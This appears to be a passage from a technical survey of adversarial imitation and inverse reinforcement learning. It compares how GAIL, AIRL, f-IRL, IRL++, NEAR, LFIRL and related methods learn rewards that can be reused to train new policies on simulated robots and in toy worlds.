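The table compares GAIL with TRAIL, the method the paper proposes. Both stop an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed high for ten steps, so that successful behaviour seldom appears among the policy's samples. Image augmentation means randomly changing the colours, cropping and rotation of the camera images during discriminator training. The scores are approximate averages of the best result in the first 12 hours of training.

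| Task | Image augmentation | GAIL | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

Żołna and colleagues found that GAIL failed when two irrelevant objects were present. Its discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the demonstrator perfectly without using the arm's movements.

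Żołna and colleagues changed the scene and the data to test directly whether the discriminator's response to the extra blocks harms the policy. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output, could show that response but not its effect on the policy.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* started the policy's training episodes from positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use block positions to tell the policy from the demonstrations. GAIL then did much better, even though the evaluation still used ordinary random positions. The extra blocks were still in view, so their presence alone had not caused the failure. In another test, with the original blocks but a different gripper colour in the demonstrations, GAIL's performance fell, while TRAIL still solved the task.

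GAIL's discriminator scored its training demonstrations close to 1 but scored 25 newly recorded ones below 0.5, so it misclassified genuine demonstrations as the policy's behaviour. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar scores to both sets. This check requires only a few demonstrations set aside before the run, without the true reward or further policy training.

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) had applied a similar test to AIRL. They measured how often the discriminator classified unseen demonstrations as coming from the learner, and treated a rate above 50% as a sign of overfitting. Training the discriminator on more data, including samples from earlier policies, sharply reduced this rate in both games they tried, Catcher and the Atari racing game Enduro.

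Testing a discriminator on unseen demonstrations can reveal that it has memorised its training demonstrations, but a low error rate is not enough to show that the reward is useful or will produce a good policy. In Enduro, compressing the images into a short code reduced overfitting more than adding data did. The compressed version had a lower error rate with 1,024 frames than the raw-image version had with about 16,000. But the amount of data affected the policy's score more than compression did.

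Żołna and colleagues imitated a discriminator that relies entirely on irrelevant features by fixing the reward at 1 for every frame of the demonstrations and 0 for every frame of the policy's own behaviour. On the basic lifting task, policies still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because the reinforcement-learning algorithm also trained on the rewarded demonstrations. With the extra blocks, they scored less than 5 out of 200.

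TRAIL gives the discriminator examples that differ only in irrelevant ways and penalises it for telling them apart. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the demonstrator nor the policy has done much. If the discriminator correctly identifies the source of at least half of these frames, training pushes it to classify them less accurately. The same frames could be used to test any saved discriminator, because one that can tell the demonstrator from the policy this early must be using something other than skill.

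General-purpose regularisation was less effective. Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs block positions to detect whether the arm is lifting the right block, so a general limit on its sensitivity can't make it ignore only the irrelevant positions.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to remove irrelevant features without identifying them. Their penalty favours features that predict the demonstrator equally well across settings, such as demonstrations from different people. A feature that identifies only one person's demonstrations should lose influence.

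In a two-dimensional navigation task, the penalty improved the average return in only 16 of 32 comparisons across GAIL and AIRL, four penalty strengths and four numbers of discriminator updates, although the paper reports a consistent benefit. The results on simulated robots were better. With soft actor-critic, the penalty raised GAIL's return on the Ant from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrator's 4,304. On the Half-Cheetah, the return rose from 942 to 2,353, still far below the demonstrator's 9,019.

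Both TRAIL and the invariance penalty improved policies that trained alongside the discriminator. Neither set of experiments trained a new policy on the frozen reward, so the results don't show whether a discriminator that ignores irrelevant features still depends on the policy it last trained against.

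## Training methods that produce a reusable reward

The final discriminator from an adversarial run often works poorly as a fixed reward. To get a more reusable reward, researchers have tried training the policy longer between reward updates, training the reward on more varied data, and finishing reward training before policy training begins.

Which of these methods helps depends on why new policies fail. The policy that maximizes the reward may be bad, as when an overvalued square on the six-square board makes settling in D worthwhile. Or that policy may be good but hard to find.

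The arbitrary potentials from the board's shaping example cause the second problem. Crossing the gap from B to C earns −4.1 and entering G earns 0, while pushing against the edge in B earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 each time. Crossing is still better, since pushing forever adds up to −5. But the running total for pushing stays above −4.1 for 16 steps, so an agent that plans fewer than 17 steps ahead will stay in B. With the unshaped reward, planning two steps ahead is enough.

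### Training the policy further between reward updates

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, derived a gradient for classical algorithms, which solve for the best policy before each reward update. Their method looks for a reward whose maximum-entropy policy visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. It measures the mismatch between the demonstrator's state distribution p_E(s) and the policy's p_π(s) with an f-divergence L, whose gradient is

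∇L = (1/αT) Cov_π( Σₜ h(p_E(sₜ)/p_π(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

Here α is the weight on the entropy bonus, T is the length of an episode, and the covariance is taken over whole trajectories of the policy. The function h is −u for the forward KL divergence, 1 − log u for the reverse KL divergence and −log(1 + u) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All three fall as the ratio u rises. A trajectory through states that the policy visits too rarely therefore has a low first sum, and gradient descent raises the rewards along it.

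Suppose each episode in the two-state world is a single choice between A and B, with α = 1 and a separate reward for each state. The demonstrator chooses A 80% of the time and the learner 50%. With the forward KL divergence, the gradient is −0.3 for A's reward and 0.3 for B's, so a descent step raises A's reward and lowers B's. If the learner overshoots to 90%, the gradient becomes 0.1 for A's reward and −0.1 for B's, so the step reverses direction. Once the learner reaches 80%, the gradient is zero and the rewards stop changing. A's reward is then log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than B's, which is the gap at which a maximum-entropy policy chooses A 80% of the time.

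GAIL's log-ratio reward would be zero in both states at that point. f-IRL also uses a discriminator to estimate the ratio p_E/p_π, but it uses the estimate only to adjust a separate reward network. That network keeps its values when the ratio reaches 1.

The formula assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward and that the estimated ratio is exact. In practice, Ni and colleagues train the existing policy for ten more episodes, keeping its old experience, and then take one gradient step on the reward. Because they don't solve for the best policy at each update, f-IRL as tested is still an interleaved method. On simulated robots, they also compute the covariance on an equal mix of the policy's and the demonstrator's trajectories, because the exact gradient gave too little guidance when the two were far apart. This biases the gradient until the policy matches the demonstrator.

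Ni and colleagues tested the rewards by using soft actor-critic to train new policies from scratch until they converged. The table shows these policies' true returns as a share of the demonstrator's, and all the rewards were learned from a single demonstration. The f-IRL figures are averages over the three divergences, and "MaxEnt" is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward network.

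| Robot | f-IRL, co-trained policy | f-IRL, new policy | MaxEnt, co-trained policy | MaxEnt, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The new policies did about as well as the co-trained ones or better, whereas new policies trained on AIRL's rewards in PointMaze did far worse. The improvement on the Ant from 0.54 to 0.79 is uncertain because the co-trained policies' returns averaged 3,179 with a standard deviation of 2,721 over three seeds, and the retraining scores have no measure of spread.

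HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so episode endings cannot explain the result there. On Hopper, 0.93 of the demonstrator's return is about 3,340, more than three times what Kostrikov and colleagues reached with a constant reward. The Walker2d and Ant scores are harder to interpret without a constant-reward control.

f-IRL and MaxEnt scored so similarly that the choice of divergence probably matters less than what the two methods share. Both add small corrections to a persistent reward and train the policy for ten episodes between corrections. The experiment does not show which of these matters more. The comparison with AIRL does not help much either, because AIRL had already failed at imitation on HalfCheetah. Its co-trained policy reached only 0.19, and a new policy trained on its reward scored −0.03.

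The extra policy training takes many environment steps. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, measured how many using the f-IRL code. Each reward update needed 5,000 steps to train the policy and another 10,000 to collect data for the reward. To reach 70% of the demonstrator's return, MaxEnt took 126 updates (about 1.9 million steps) on Hopper and 296 updates (about 4.4 million steps) on Walker2d.

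They reduced the number of updates by adding the demonstrator's transitions to the policy's training data and by using the demonstrator's next action when estimating the value of a demonstrated state. With both changes, the Hopper needed 7 updates and the Walker2d 88. The number fell from 245 to 115 on the HalfCheetah and from 242 to 93 on the Ant.

Wu and Choudhury scored only policies trained alongside the reward. Their shortcut, training the policy on the demonstrator's transitions, could make the reward worse for training new policies. The policy makes fewer beginner's mistakes, so the reward network has fewer chances to learn to penalize them. McKinney and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when the policies that generated samples had more practice. Training new policies on rewards learned with and without the shortcut would show whether it makes the reward worse.

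### Changing the data in interleaved training

Sapora and colleagues developed IRL++ after new policies trained on their GAIL-style baseline's rewards failed. IRL++ keeps the interleaved training, which takes less compute, but changes what the discriminator trains on. It makes three main changes, each meant to train the reward on more of the behaviour that a new policy will produce.

**A policy buffer** stores the trajectories of every earlier policy, so the discriminator can train on the whole history instead of only the latest samples. This assumes that a new policy will make mistakes similar to those of past policies. The main drawback is the memory needed to store the trajectories.

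**Ensembles** average the rewards of five discriminators to reduce the effect of one network assigning a high reward to an unvisited state by chance. Each discriminator trains on data from a different policy, because five networks trained on the same states might make the same errors. This requires training five policies rather than one. Luo and colleagues instead average discriminators saved at different stages of a single run.

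**Random policy resets** occasionally replace the policy trained alongside the reward with a new one, discarding what the old policy had learned. The probability of a reset falls steadily during training, so the last policy has time to match the demonstrator. Training resembles a classical algorithm that repeatedly retrains its policy at first, and later becomes ordinary interleaved training.

In an ablation on the Ant, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards at the end of training. The single-policy versions also used five discriminators, so the difference between the two columns reflects more varied policies, not the averaging of networks.

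| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Full method without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full method without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the largest difference. With five policies, adding them to the baseline raised its correlation nearly to the full method's, and removing them from the full method lost most of the gain. This may be because a buffer contains only the beginner's mistakes made by the first policies, while each reset produces new ones. The reward network does not seem to have been too small, since a larger one reduced the full method's correlation from 0.67 to 0.51.

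The effects of the changes depend on how they are combined. The full method without resets still has the buffer and a penalty on the reward network, but its correlation is 0.25, lower than the 0.43 of the baseline with only a buffer added. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain this gap, since most standard errors in the five-policy column are about 0.02.

The ablation is also an indirect test of reusability. It uses states that the learner visited, which may not include the states where a new policy starts. Correlation can be low even for a correct reward, if it differs from the true reward only by shaping. The retraining curves are better evidence that IRL++ as a whole works, but they do not show how much each change contributed.

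### Evolving a shaping term

Even IRL++ rewards were slow to learn from on the Walker and the Ant, and more reward learning of the same kind would not necessarily help. The objective that Sapora and colleagues start from is the difference between two returns under the learned reward:

J(demonstrator, r) − J(learner, r)

The shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without a discount, and the last step of an episode is treated as a transition back to its starting state. The terms then add up to zero over every episode, so no episode's return changes, and the objective has the same value whether the shaped reward is easy or hard to learn from. A penalty like IQ-Learn's would favour small rewards rather than ones that are easy to learn from.

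The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, and the obvious substitute is the *critic*, the value network of a policy that already performs well. But a critic is likely to be accurate only in states its policy visits, and a new policy most needs guidance in the states that policy doesn't visit.

Sapora and colleagues therefore freeze the reward and search for a potential that speeds up training. They call the combination of IRL++ and this search EvIL. The search uses *evolution strategies*, which improve a network by trying random changes to its weights. In each generation, the algorithm makes 64 variants of the potential network. For each variant, it trains a new policy on the shaped reward and records the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves early. It then moves the network's weights towards the variants that scored best.

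The true reward is unknown, so the learning curve measures return under the learned reward. A variant cannot improve its score just by adding more reward, because the shaping terms cancel over an episode.

This search needs far more training than it saves on any single policy. Testing 64 variants in each of 300 generations takes 19,200 short training runs. On the Hopper and Walker, each run covered the first 20% of normal training, so the total equaled 3,840 full runs. Sapora and colleagues recommend the method only where a simulator that takes little compute can replace the real environment.

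New policies trained on the evolved rewards matched or exceeded the demonstrator on the Hopper and Humanoid. On the Ant they scored thousands of points above those trained on the baseline reward. Using the demonstrator's own critic as the potential helped on the Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. In theory, the unshaped, critic-shaped and evolved versions of one reward all have the same best policy. The differences in their results are therefore evidence that good policies can be hard to find even when the reward allows them.

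An evolved shaping term cannot fix a reward whose best policy is bad. If the learned reward made settling in D optimal on the six-square board, a successful search would produce a potential that leads new policies to D sooner. Comparing how much learned reward a new policy and the demonstrations each collect, as in the retraining protocol, can reveal this problem before the search begins.

Sapora and colleagues also retrained policies in two kinds of altered environment they had not used to learn the reward. In one, a random action replaced the policy's choice 5% of the time, which forced robots into states missing from the demonstrations. In the other, they tested ten variants of each robot with different limb sizes and joint ranges. The Hopper's foot length varied by 10% either way, while the sizes of the Ant's leg parts ranged from 0.05 to 0.11.

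In both tests, policies trained on the evolved rewards beat those trained on the unshaped IRL++ rewards, which beat behavioural cloning. Cloning's performance declined most when the limbs changed. These results are encouraging for using learned rewards to adapt behaviour, but cloning was a weak baseline because it had no training in the altered environments. The comparison also lacks policies trained in those environments on the true reward, so it doesn't show how much performance was lost by using learned rewards instead.

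A learned reward can also serve as a potential for another task. Ni and colleagues tried this in a 6-by-6 room where an agent had 30 steps to reach a small region in the far corner for a reward of 1. Two other corners offered 0.1, and soft actor-critic without help always settled for one of them. They first learned a reward r_prior for visiting the whole room evenly, then added the following term to the task's reward, with weight λ:

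λ(γ r_prior(s′) − r_prior(s))

Using an uncertain learned reward as a potential for reward shaping is relatively safe, because the reward's errors cannot change the best policy as long as the code handles the end of each episode correctly. In one experiment, the learned reward increased with distance from the starting corner, so the shaping term encouraged the agent to explore. Potentials from f-IRL produced good final scores over a wider range of settings than those from adversarial methods.

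### Fixing the reward before training a policy

A reward learned entirely before policy training cannot depend on a co-trained policy, because there isn't one. Diwan and colleagues took this approach with NEAR, the method they compared with AMP's changing discriminator. It starts from pairs of consecutive states in motion-capture recordings and adds random noise of different strengths. A network then learns to output a number whose slope points from each noisy pair back to the original, a technique called *denoising score matching*. Around a single recorded pair x, the ideal output for a noisy pair x′ is, up to a constant,

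−‖x′ − x‖² / (2σ²)

where σ is the strength of the noise. The reward is highest at the recorded movement and falls smoothly around it. Strong noise makes it informative far from the data, where an untrained policy starts, while weak noise makes it more precise near the data.

NEAR therefore begins with strong noise and switches to weaker noise as the policy improves, or back again if the policy gets worse. The switching reintroduces a changing reward, and Diwan and colleagues found that the policy's return often fell when the noise level changed. In an ablation, they kept a single noise level throughout:

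| Motion | Pose error, changing noise level (m) | Pose error, fixed noise level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Running | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Crane pose | 0.94 | 1.38 |

A fixed level was enough for walking and running. The crane pose seemed to benefit from switching, but errors at the fixed level varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.8 over five runs.

NEAR computes its reward by dividing a single network's output for each pair of states by the noise level, σ. Taken literally, this definition means that changing σ only rescales the reward and cannot change how it ranks movements. NEAR then subtracts a baseline calculated from the policy's returns in the last three iterations and passes the result through a function that flattens large values, so the final training signal still depends on the policy's recent performance. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward should save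 the network and choose a fixed form of processing, particularly if episodes can end early.

NEAR also needs enough data to learn the distribution of the demonstrated movements. With only one recorded clip, its pose error was higher than AMP's on a mummy-style walk (0.66 versus 0.41) and a spinning kick (0.78 versus 0.58). Diwan and colleagues suggest that AMP is less affected by scarce data because its discriminator only has to separate two sets of movements, not model the whole distribution of one of them.

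A more basic assumption is that resembling the demonstrations is the right goal. Suppose the reward in the two-state world were the logarithm of how often the demonstrator visits each state. The reward would be log 0.8 = −0.22 in A and log 0.2 = −1.61 in B. A policy that maximised this fixed reward without an entropy bonus would always stay in A, although the demonstrator spends a fifth of its time in B, so the search can succeed completely and still produce the wrong behaviour.

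Something similar may happen in practice. Diwan and colleagues report that policies tend to get stuck in what they describe as a local optimum when the recordings contain the same movement both forwards and backwards. The problem might be the reward rather than the search, since a character that rocked back and forth between two common poses could collect as much reward as one that performed the full motion.

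Adding an ordinary task reward can rule out some of these unwanted solutions. When Diwan and colleagues combined each learned reward with a reward for reaching a target, NEAR's task return for running was 1.74, compared with −0.15 for AMP. For walking, NEAR's return was 2.75 and AMP's was 2.23, a gap smaller than NEAR's variation between runs. They also combined rewards learned from different motions to train a character to wave while walking.

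Mu and colleagues went further in reusing a frozen reward with SMP, published in December 2025 and also based on score matching. They trained one general model of movement on recordings in 100 styles, then derived a separate reward for each style from it without using the recordings again or training the model further. They used the same frozen style rewards to train policies for different tasks, and report motion quality comparable to that of the best adversarial methods. They could also combine styles to create new ones that were not in the recordings.

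These results are the most direct demonstration so far that one frozen reward can train many policies. Such a reward captures style, and the task rewards supply the goals. Motion-capture recordings have no known true reward, so the experiments cannot show whether SMP recovers what a demonstrator was trying to achieve.

LFIRL also finishes learning its reward before policy training, but it is designed to recover the demonstrator's goals. It models the demonstrator's actions with a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into similar actions. This model also gives the direction in which a small change to an action would make it more typical of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model and the reference policy is uniform, that direction matches the slope of Q with respect to the action.

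The slopes leave the overall level of Q in each state unknown. LFIRL fills the gap with an offset b(s), chosen mainly to keep the implied rewards small and to give states after the end of an episode a value of zero. Adding the offset to both Q and V changes the reward by

b(s) − γb(s′)

which is shaping with Φ = −b. In theory, then, leaving out the offset should not change the best policy, provided that it is zero after an episode ends. Yet Chen and colleagues found that performance fell consistently without it.

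The drop could mean that the unadjusted reward was harder to learn from, as in the evolved-shaping experiments, or that the best policy had changed, either because the missing offset gave endings the wrong value or because LFIRL clips extreme rewards. Training the policy for much longer on the unadjusted reward would help separate these explanations, since extra training can overcome slow learning but not a wrong reward.

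Learning the reward in separate stages saves time. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, LFIRL took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze, compared with 1.38 hours for the fastest alternative. On simulated kitchen tasks, it took 1.87 hours, compared with 3.33. The saving is largest for someone who wants only the reward, because anyone who also wants a new policy still has to train it on that reward.

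LFIRL relies more on its demonstrations. It learns the slope of Q from actions near the demonstrator's, so later stages cannot make up for sparse data. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze and 19 for the kitchen, and performance fell when they kept only a half or a quarter of them. f-IRL worked with one demonstration per robot, but it had to train a policy in the environment repeatedly to learn its reward.

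## Rewards that depend only on the state

Keeping old samples or resetting the policy can reduce policy dependence, but dynamics dependence can remain even when training goes perfectly. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a room with the goal, the right to an empty room, and the only action in either room leads back to the hall. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with γ = 0.9 goes left 90% of the time. The basic form of AIRL should return f = log π_E, which is log 0.9 = −0.11 for going left and log 0.1 = −2.30 for going right.

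If the two rooms are swapped, going left still earns −0.11 but now leads to the empty room. A new policy trained on f with the entropy bonus goes left 90% of the time, so it finds the goal on only one trip in ten. A reward attached to the goal room avoids this. If acting in the goal room earns 2.44 and acting anywhere else earns 0, a maximum-entropy agent goes left 90% of the time before the swap and right 90% of the time after it.

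Fu and colleagues use a world with the same layout to argue that a reward must depend only on the state to be correct under all dynamics. That is slightly too strong, because a reward can also safely depend on the next state. If the network stored −0.11 for entering the goal room and −2.30 for entering the empty one, then after the swap a new policy would go right. The error comes from storing a value for each action when that value depends on where the action used to lead.

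### Separating the reward from the shaping

A network that takes only the current state as input would give left and right the same value, so it could not serve as f on its own. Gleave and Toyer point out that f has to depend on the action or the next state, because its target is the advantage. Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

AIRL trains g and h together inside the discriminator. Afterwards the user keeps g as the learned reward and discards h, which is only shaping. This is AIRL's *decomposed reward*. Under deterministic dynamics, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g = r and h = V give exactly the f that the discriminator needs. The theorem that Fu and colleagues prove says that no other pair does, apart from added constants. Kang and Gleave and Toyer set out its conditions:

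1. The true reward depends only on the state.
2. Both g and h take only a state as input.
3. The dynamics are deterministic, and γ is greater than zero.
4. All states are linked. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of direct links also count.
5. Training reaches the exact optimum, so f equals the advantage on every transition that can occur.

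The proof is short. Take any pair g and h that fits, and write Δ = h − V. Equating the two expressions for f and rearranging gives

γΔ(s′) = Δ(s) − [g(s) − r(s)]

The right-hand side doesn't involve s′, so Δ must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Directly linked states therefore share a value, and so do states joined by a chain of links. If all states are linked in one of these ways, Δ is a constant c, and substituting it back gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

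The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. Gleave and Toyer warn that AIRL is not generally guaranteed to converge to the optimum the theorem assumes. The added constant can also matter when episodes vary in length.

### When several state-only rewards fit

The hall and its two rooms violate the linking condition. The rooms are linked because the hall can lead to either one, but the hall isn't linked to them because each room leads only to the hall. The table shows two versions of g and h that produce the same f on every transition.

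| State | g (true reward) | h | g (alternative) | h (alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 12.12 | 2.20 | 12.12 |
| Goal room | 2.44 | 13.35 | 0 | 10.91 |
| Empty room | 0 | 10.91 | −2.44 | 8.47 |

The alternative rewards the agent for being in the hall and gives it nothing for being in the goal room. It still explains the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly, because the agent is in the hall on every second step whatever it does. Cao and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent always alternates between two sets of states. Adding c to the rewards in one set and subtracting c/γ from those in the other doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

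Letting the agent wait in the hall would expose the error, although swapping the rooms would not. If we ignore the entropy bonus, waiting forever earns 2.20 × 10 = 22 under the alternative reward, while going back and forth to the goal earns 11.6. Under the true reward, waiting earns nothing and going back and forth still earns 11.6. If the demonstrator had been able to wait in the hall during training, the hall could have led to all three states, which would have removed the ambiguity. Fu and colleagues mention adding such self-transitions as one way to satisfy the condition.

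Linking is not enough when the dynamics are random. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and each moves it to a state picked at random. All the states are linked, but the agent's choice of button carries no information about what it wants. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition that covers this case. If some state-only reward fits the behaviour, the behaviour determines that reward up to a constant if and only if every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. Kang calls this kind of requirement *completeness*.

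Random dynamics also cause a problem specific to AIRL. Its discriminator takes the next state as input, so at the optimum f should equal log π_E(a|s) whichever next state occurs. But the decomposed f depends only on s and s′, not on the action. If each door sometimes led to the wrong room, f would have to give the same value to a sensible step left and a lucky step right from the same state when both reached the goal, so it could not reach the exact optimum. Fu and colleagues describe the decomposed f in this setting as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

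*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing linking with a condition on the matrix P of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the optimal policy. The rank of P − I must be one below the number of states. This condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for recovering the reward. With the hall and two rooms, the rank is 2, as required, yet both rewards in the table fit. The paper's counterexample to linking has a middle state from which the agent stays or moves to one of two end states, each with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave an end state. The rank is 1, although the condition requires 2. But if the three moves are separate deterministic actions, all the states are linked and the original proof holds.

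Averaging over the actions before solving the equations is a mistake, because behaviour reveals the reward only through comparisons between actions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same rank condition as necessary and sufficient, and examines whether it holds as the number of states grows. The hall example shows that the condition doesn't guarantee the right reward even when it holds.

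Inverse reinforcement learning can't recover some parts of a state-only reward from any single environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a negative result for variables that the agent's actions don't influence, such as the weather or stock prices. The condition from Cao and colleagues shows why. Tomorrow's weather has the same distribution whatever a delivery robot does today, so the robot's choices can't reveal how much it dislikes rain itself. This matters only when someone reuses the reward in a setting where the robot can go indoors.

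The choice of policy optimiser can also keep the theorem from applying. Zhang and colleagues argue that training AIRL with soft actor-critic leaves a term in the reward that depends on the policy, and hence on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with PPO and using soft actor-critic only to train new policies on it. The conflict is simpler to see in AIRL's training reward, f − log π, which already contains an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic adds another. If the second bonus also has weight one, a policy trained on f = log π_E goes left only 75% of the time, so it doesn't match the demonstrator where the theorem requires it to.

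### The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested the decomposed form in three settings in 2017. In each, they learned a reward in one environment and used it to train a new policy in another.

The smallest test used the random 16-state environments in which the state–action version of AIRL had recovered a shaped advantage. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. Under a new transition matrix, the best policy for this recovered reward did as well as the best policy for the true reward, while the best policy for the state–action reward did only marginally better than acting at random. If individual transitions were random, the theorem for deterministic transitions doesn't cover this result, but the condition from Cao and colleagues probably does, since four actions in 16 states give 48 comparisons of expected values with 16 unknowns.

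The second test was PointMaze, where the path around the wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the third test, the Ant learned to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) ran similar maze and Ant tests to get baselines for their own method in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives average true returns over five runs.

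| What the experimenters transferred | Maze (Fu) | Ant (Fu) | Maze (Qureshi) | Ant (Qureshi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL reward, state–action | −31.2 | −41.4 | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| GAIL's co-trained policy | −29.9 | −58.8 | – | – |

In the original maze experiment, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. New policies trained on the state–action reward followed the old route, which the wall now blocked. With policies trained on the state-only reward, the disabled Ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original Ant had run sideways. Absolute scores differ between the two groups, but in both the state-only reward brought the disabled Ant to about 41% of the true-reward score.

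The GAIL result is narrower than the others because it comes from copying a policy, not from retraining on GAIL's discriminator. It shows only that the changes were large enough to cause a policy that had imitated well to fail.

The comparison between the two AIRL rewards is good evidence for leaving actions out of the reward, but neither group reports how well new policies trained on these rewards performed in the original environments. Policy dependence could therefore explain some of the state–action reward's failure. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

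They also made g a linear function in the maze and Ant tests, and used a neural network only for h. A linear g probably suits the Ant, whose main goal is forward speed, and its simple form limits how odd its values can be in states that training never reached. Such choices may matter as much as restricting the reward to states, since Gleave and colleagues later found that a state-only AIRL reward failed even in an unchanged maze.

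### What a reward without actions leaves out

A state-only reward cannot penalize an action for the effort it takes. Suppose the agent in the hall can open the left door with a gentle push or a hard one, and the demonstrator almost always pushes gently to save effort. Both pushes start in the hall and end in the goal room, so f has the same value for both, whatever g and h are. A policy trained on f therefore pushes hard as often as gently.

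Cao and colleagues provide a test for this that doesn't require the true reward. A state-only reward can explain a policy only if there are values v(s) such that, for every state and every pair of actions a and b,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,b])

For the two pushes, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is not, so no state-only reward fits. The test is easy to apply on a small board. On a robot, we would have to estimate both the policy and the dynamics, and small violations would be hard to distinguish from estimation error.

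Simulated robot tasks usually penalise large torques, so their true rewards violate the theorem's first condition. The effect appears even in ordinary imitation. The table compares the policies trained alongside the reward in the two versions of AIRL, using results from Fu and colleagues, who used 50 demonstrations, and Qureshi and colleagues, who used 20.

| Task | State–action (Fu) | State-only (Fu) | State–action (Qureshi) | State-only (Qureshi) |
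|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,826.3 | 121.1 |
| Ant | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 645.9 | 271.3 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 49.5 | 33.2 |
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −118.1 | −134.8 |

The state-only version did worse on all four tasks in both studies. In the original experiments, the drop was small on the Swimmer and the Pendulum but large on the Half-Cheetah, where the score halved. A random policy scored −988.4 on the Half-Cheetah, so the state-only version covered about two-thirds of the distance from random behaviour to the demonstrator's 1,811.2. In the later study it covered much less. It is unclear why the studies' results differ, and the number of demonstrations is only one of the settings that differed.

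The lack of a torque penalty in the state-only reward may also explain why the disabled Ant reached less than half of the true-reward score. Qureshi and colleagues report that Ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps, and they attribute this to the missing penalty.

On the Ant, as in Gleave and colleagues' PointMaze runs, imitation scores therefore favour the state–action version, which had the worse reward.

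### Keeping actions in the reward

Qureshi and colleagues tried to get both benefits. Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action and ties the shaping term to something other than the demonstrations:

f(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the state's *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent can influence what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state. With deterministic dynamics, it equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in one step, which is log 2 = 0.69 in the hall and 0 in either room. For robots, a separate network predicts which action led from s to s′, and more reliable predictions indicate that the agent has more control. EAIRL uses this network to learn Φ. It also adds a penalty to the policy's training that is meant to steer the policy towards states with high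 empowerment and keep it from overfitting the demonstrations.

State-only rewards gave the best results in both transfer tests. New policies trained on these rewards scored 348.4 on the disabled Ant, about 81% of the score with the true reward, and −7.01 in the maze. Imitation performance did not drop, with a score of 1,870.1 on Half-Cheetah.

Theory gives little reason to expect this. As Kang notes, AIRL cannot distinguish the true reward from its shaped versions once the reward may depend on the action. Fixing the shaping term selects one reward, but not necessarily the true one. In the hall, if f still converged to log π_E, EAIRL would recover −0.11 + 0.69 = 0.59 for going left and −2.30 + 0.69 = −1.61 for going right. The difference between the doors is the same as before, and the reward still favours the left door after the swap.

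The success must therefore come from something the ideal solution leaves out. The penalty on the policy is one candidate, since it could have led the co-trained policy to try more varied behaviour and so given the reward network a wider range of mistakes to learn from. EAIRL changes both the shaping term and the policy's training, so the comparison with AIRL can't separate their effects. Running AIRL with its ordinary decomposed reward and the same policy penalty would separate them.

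Another variant, *oIRL* (2020), divides the task into *options* and learns a separate state-only reward for each. An option is a sub-policy that runs for several steps, such as walking up to a block, and a higher-level policy decides which option to use. The rewards still cannot penalise a single large torque, but they can differ between walking to a block and pushing it.

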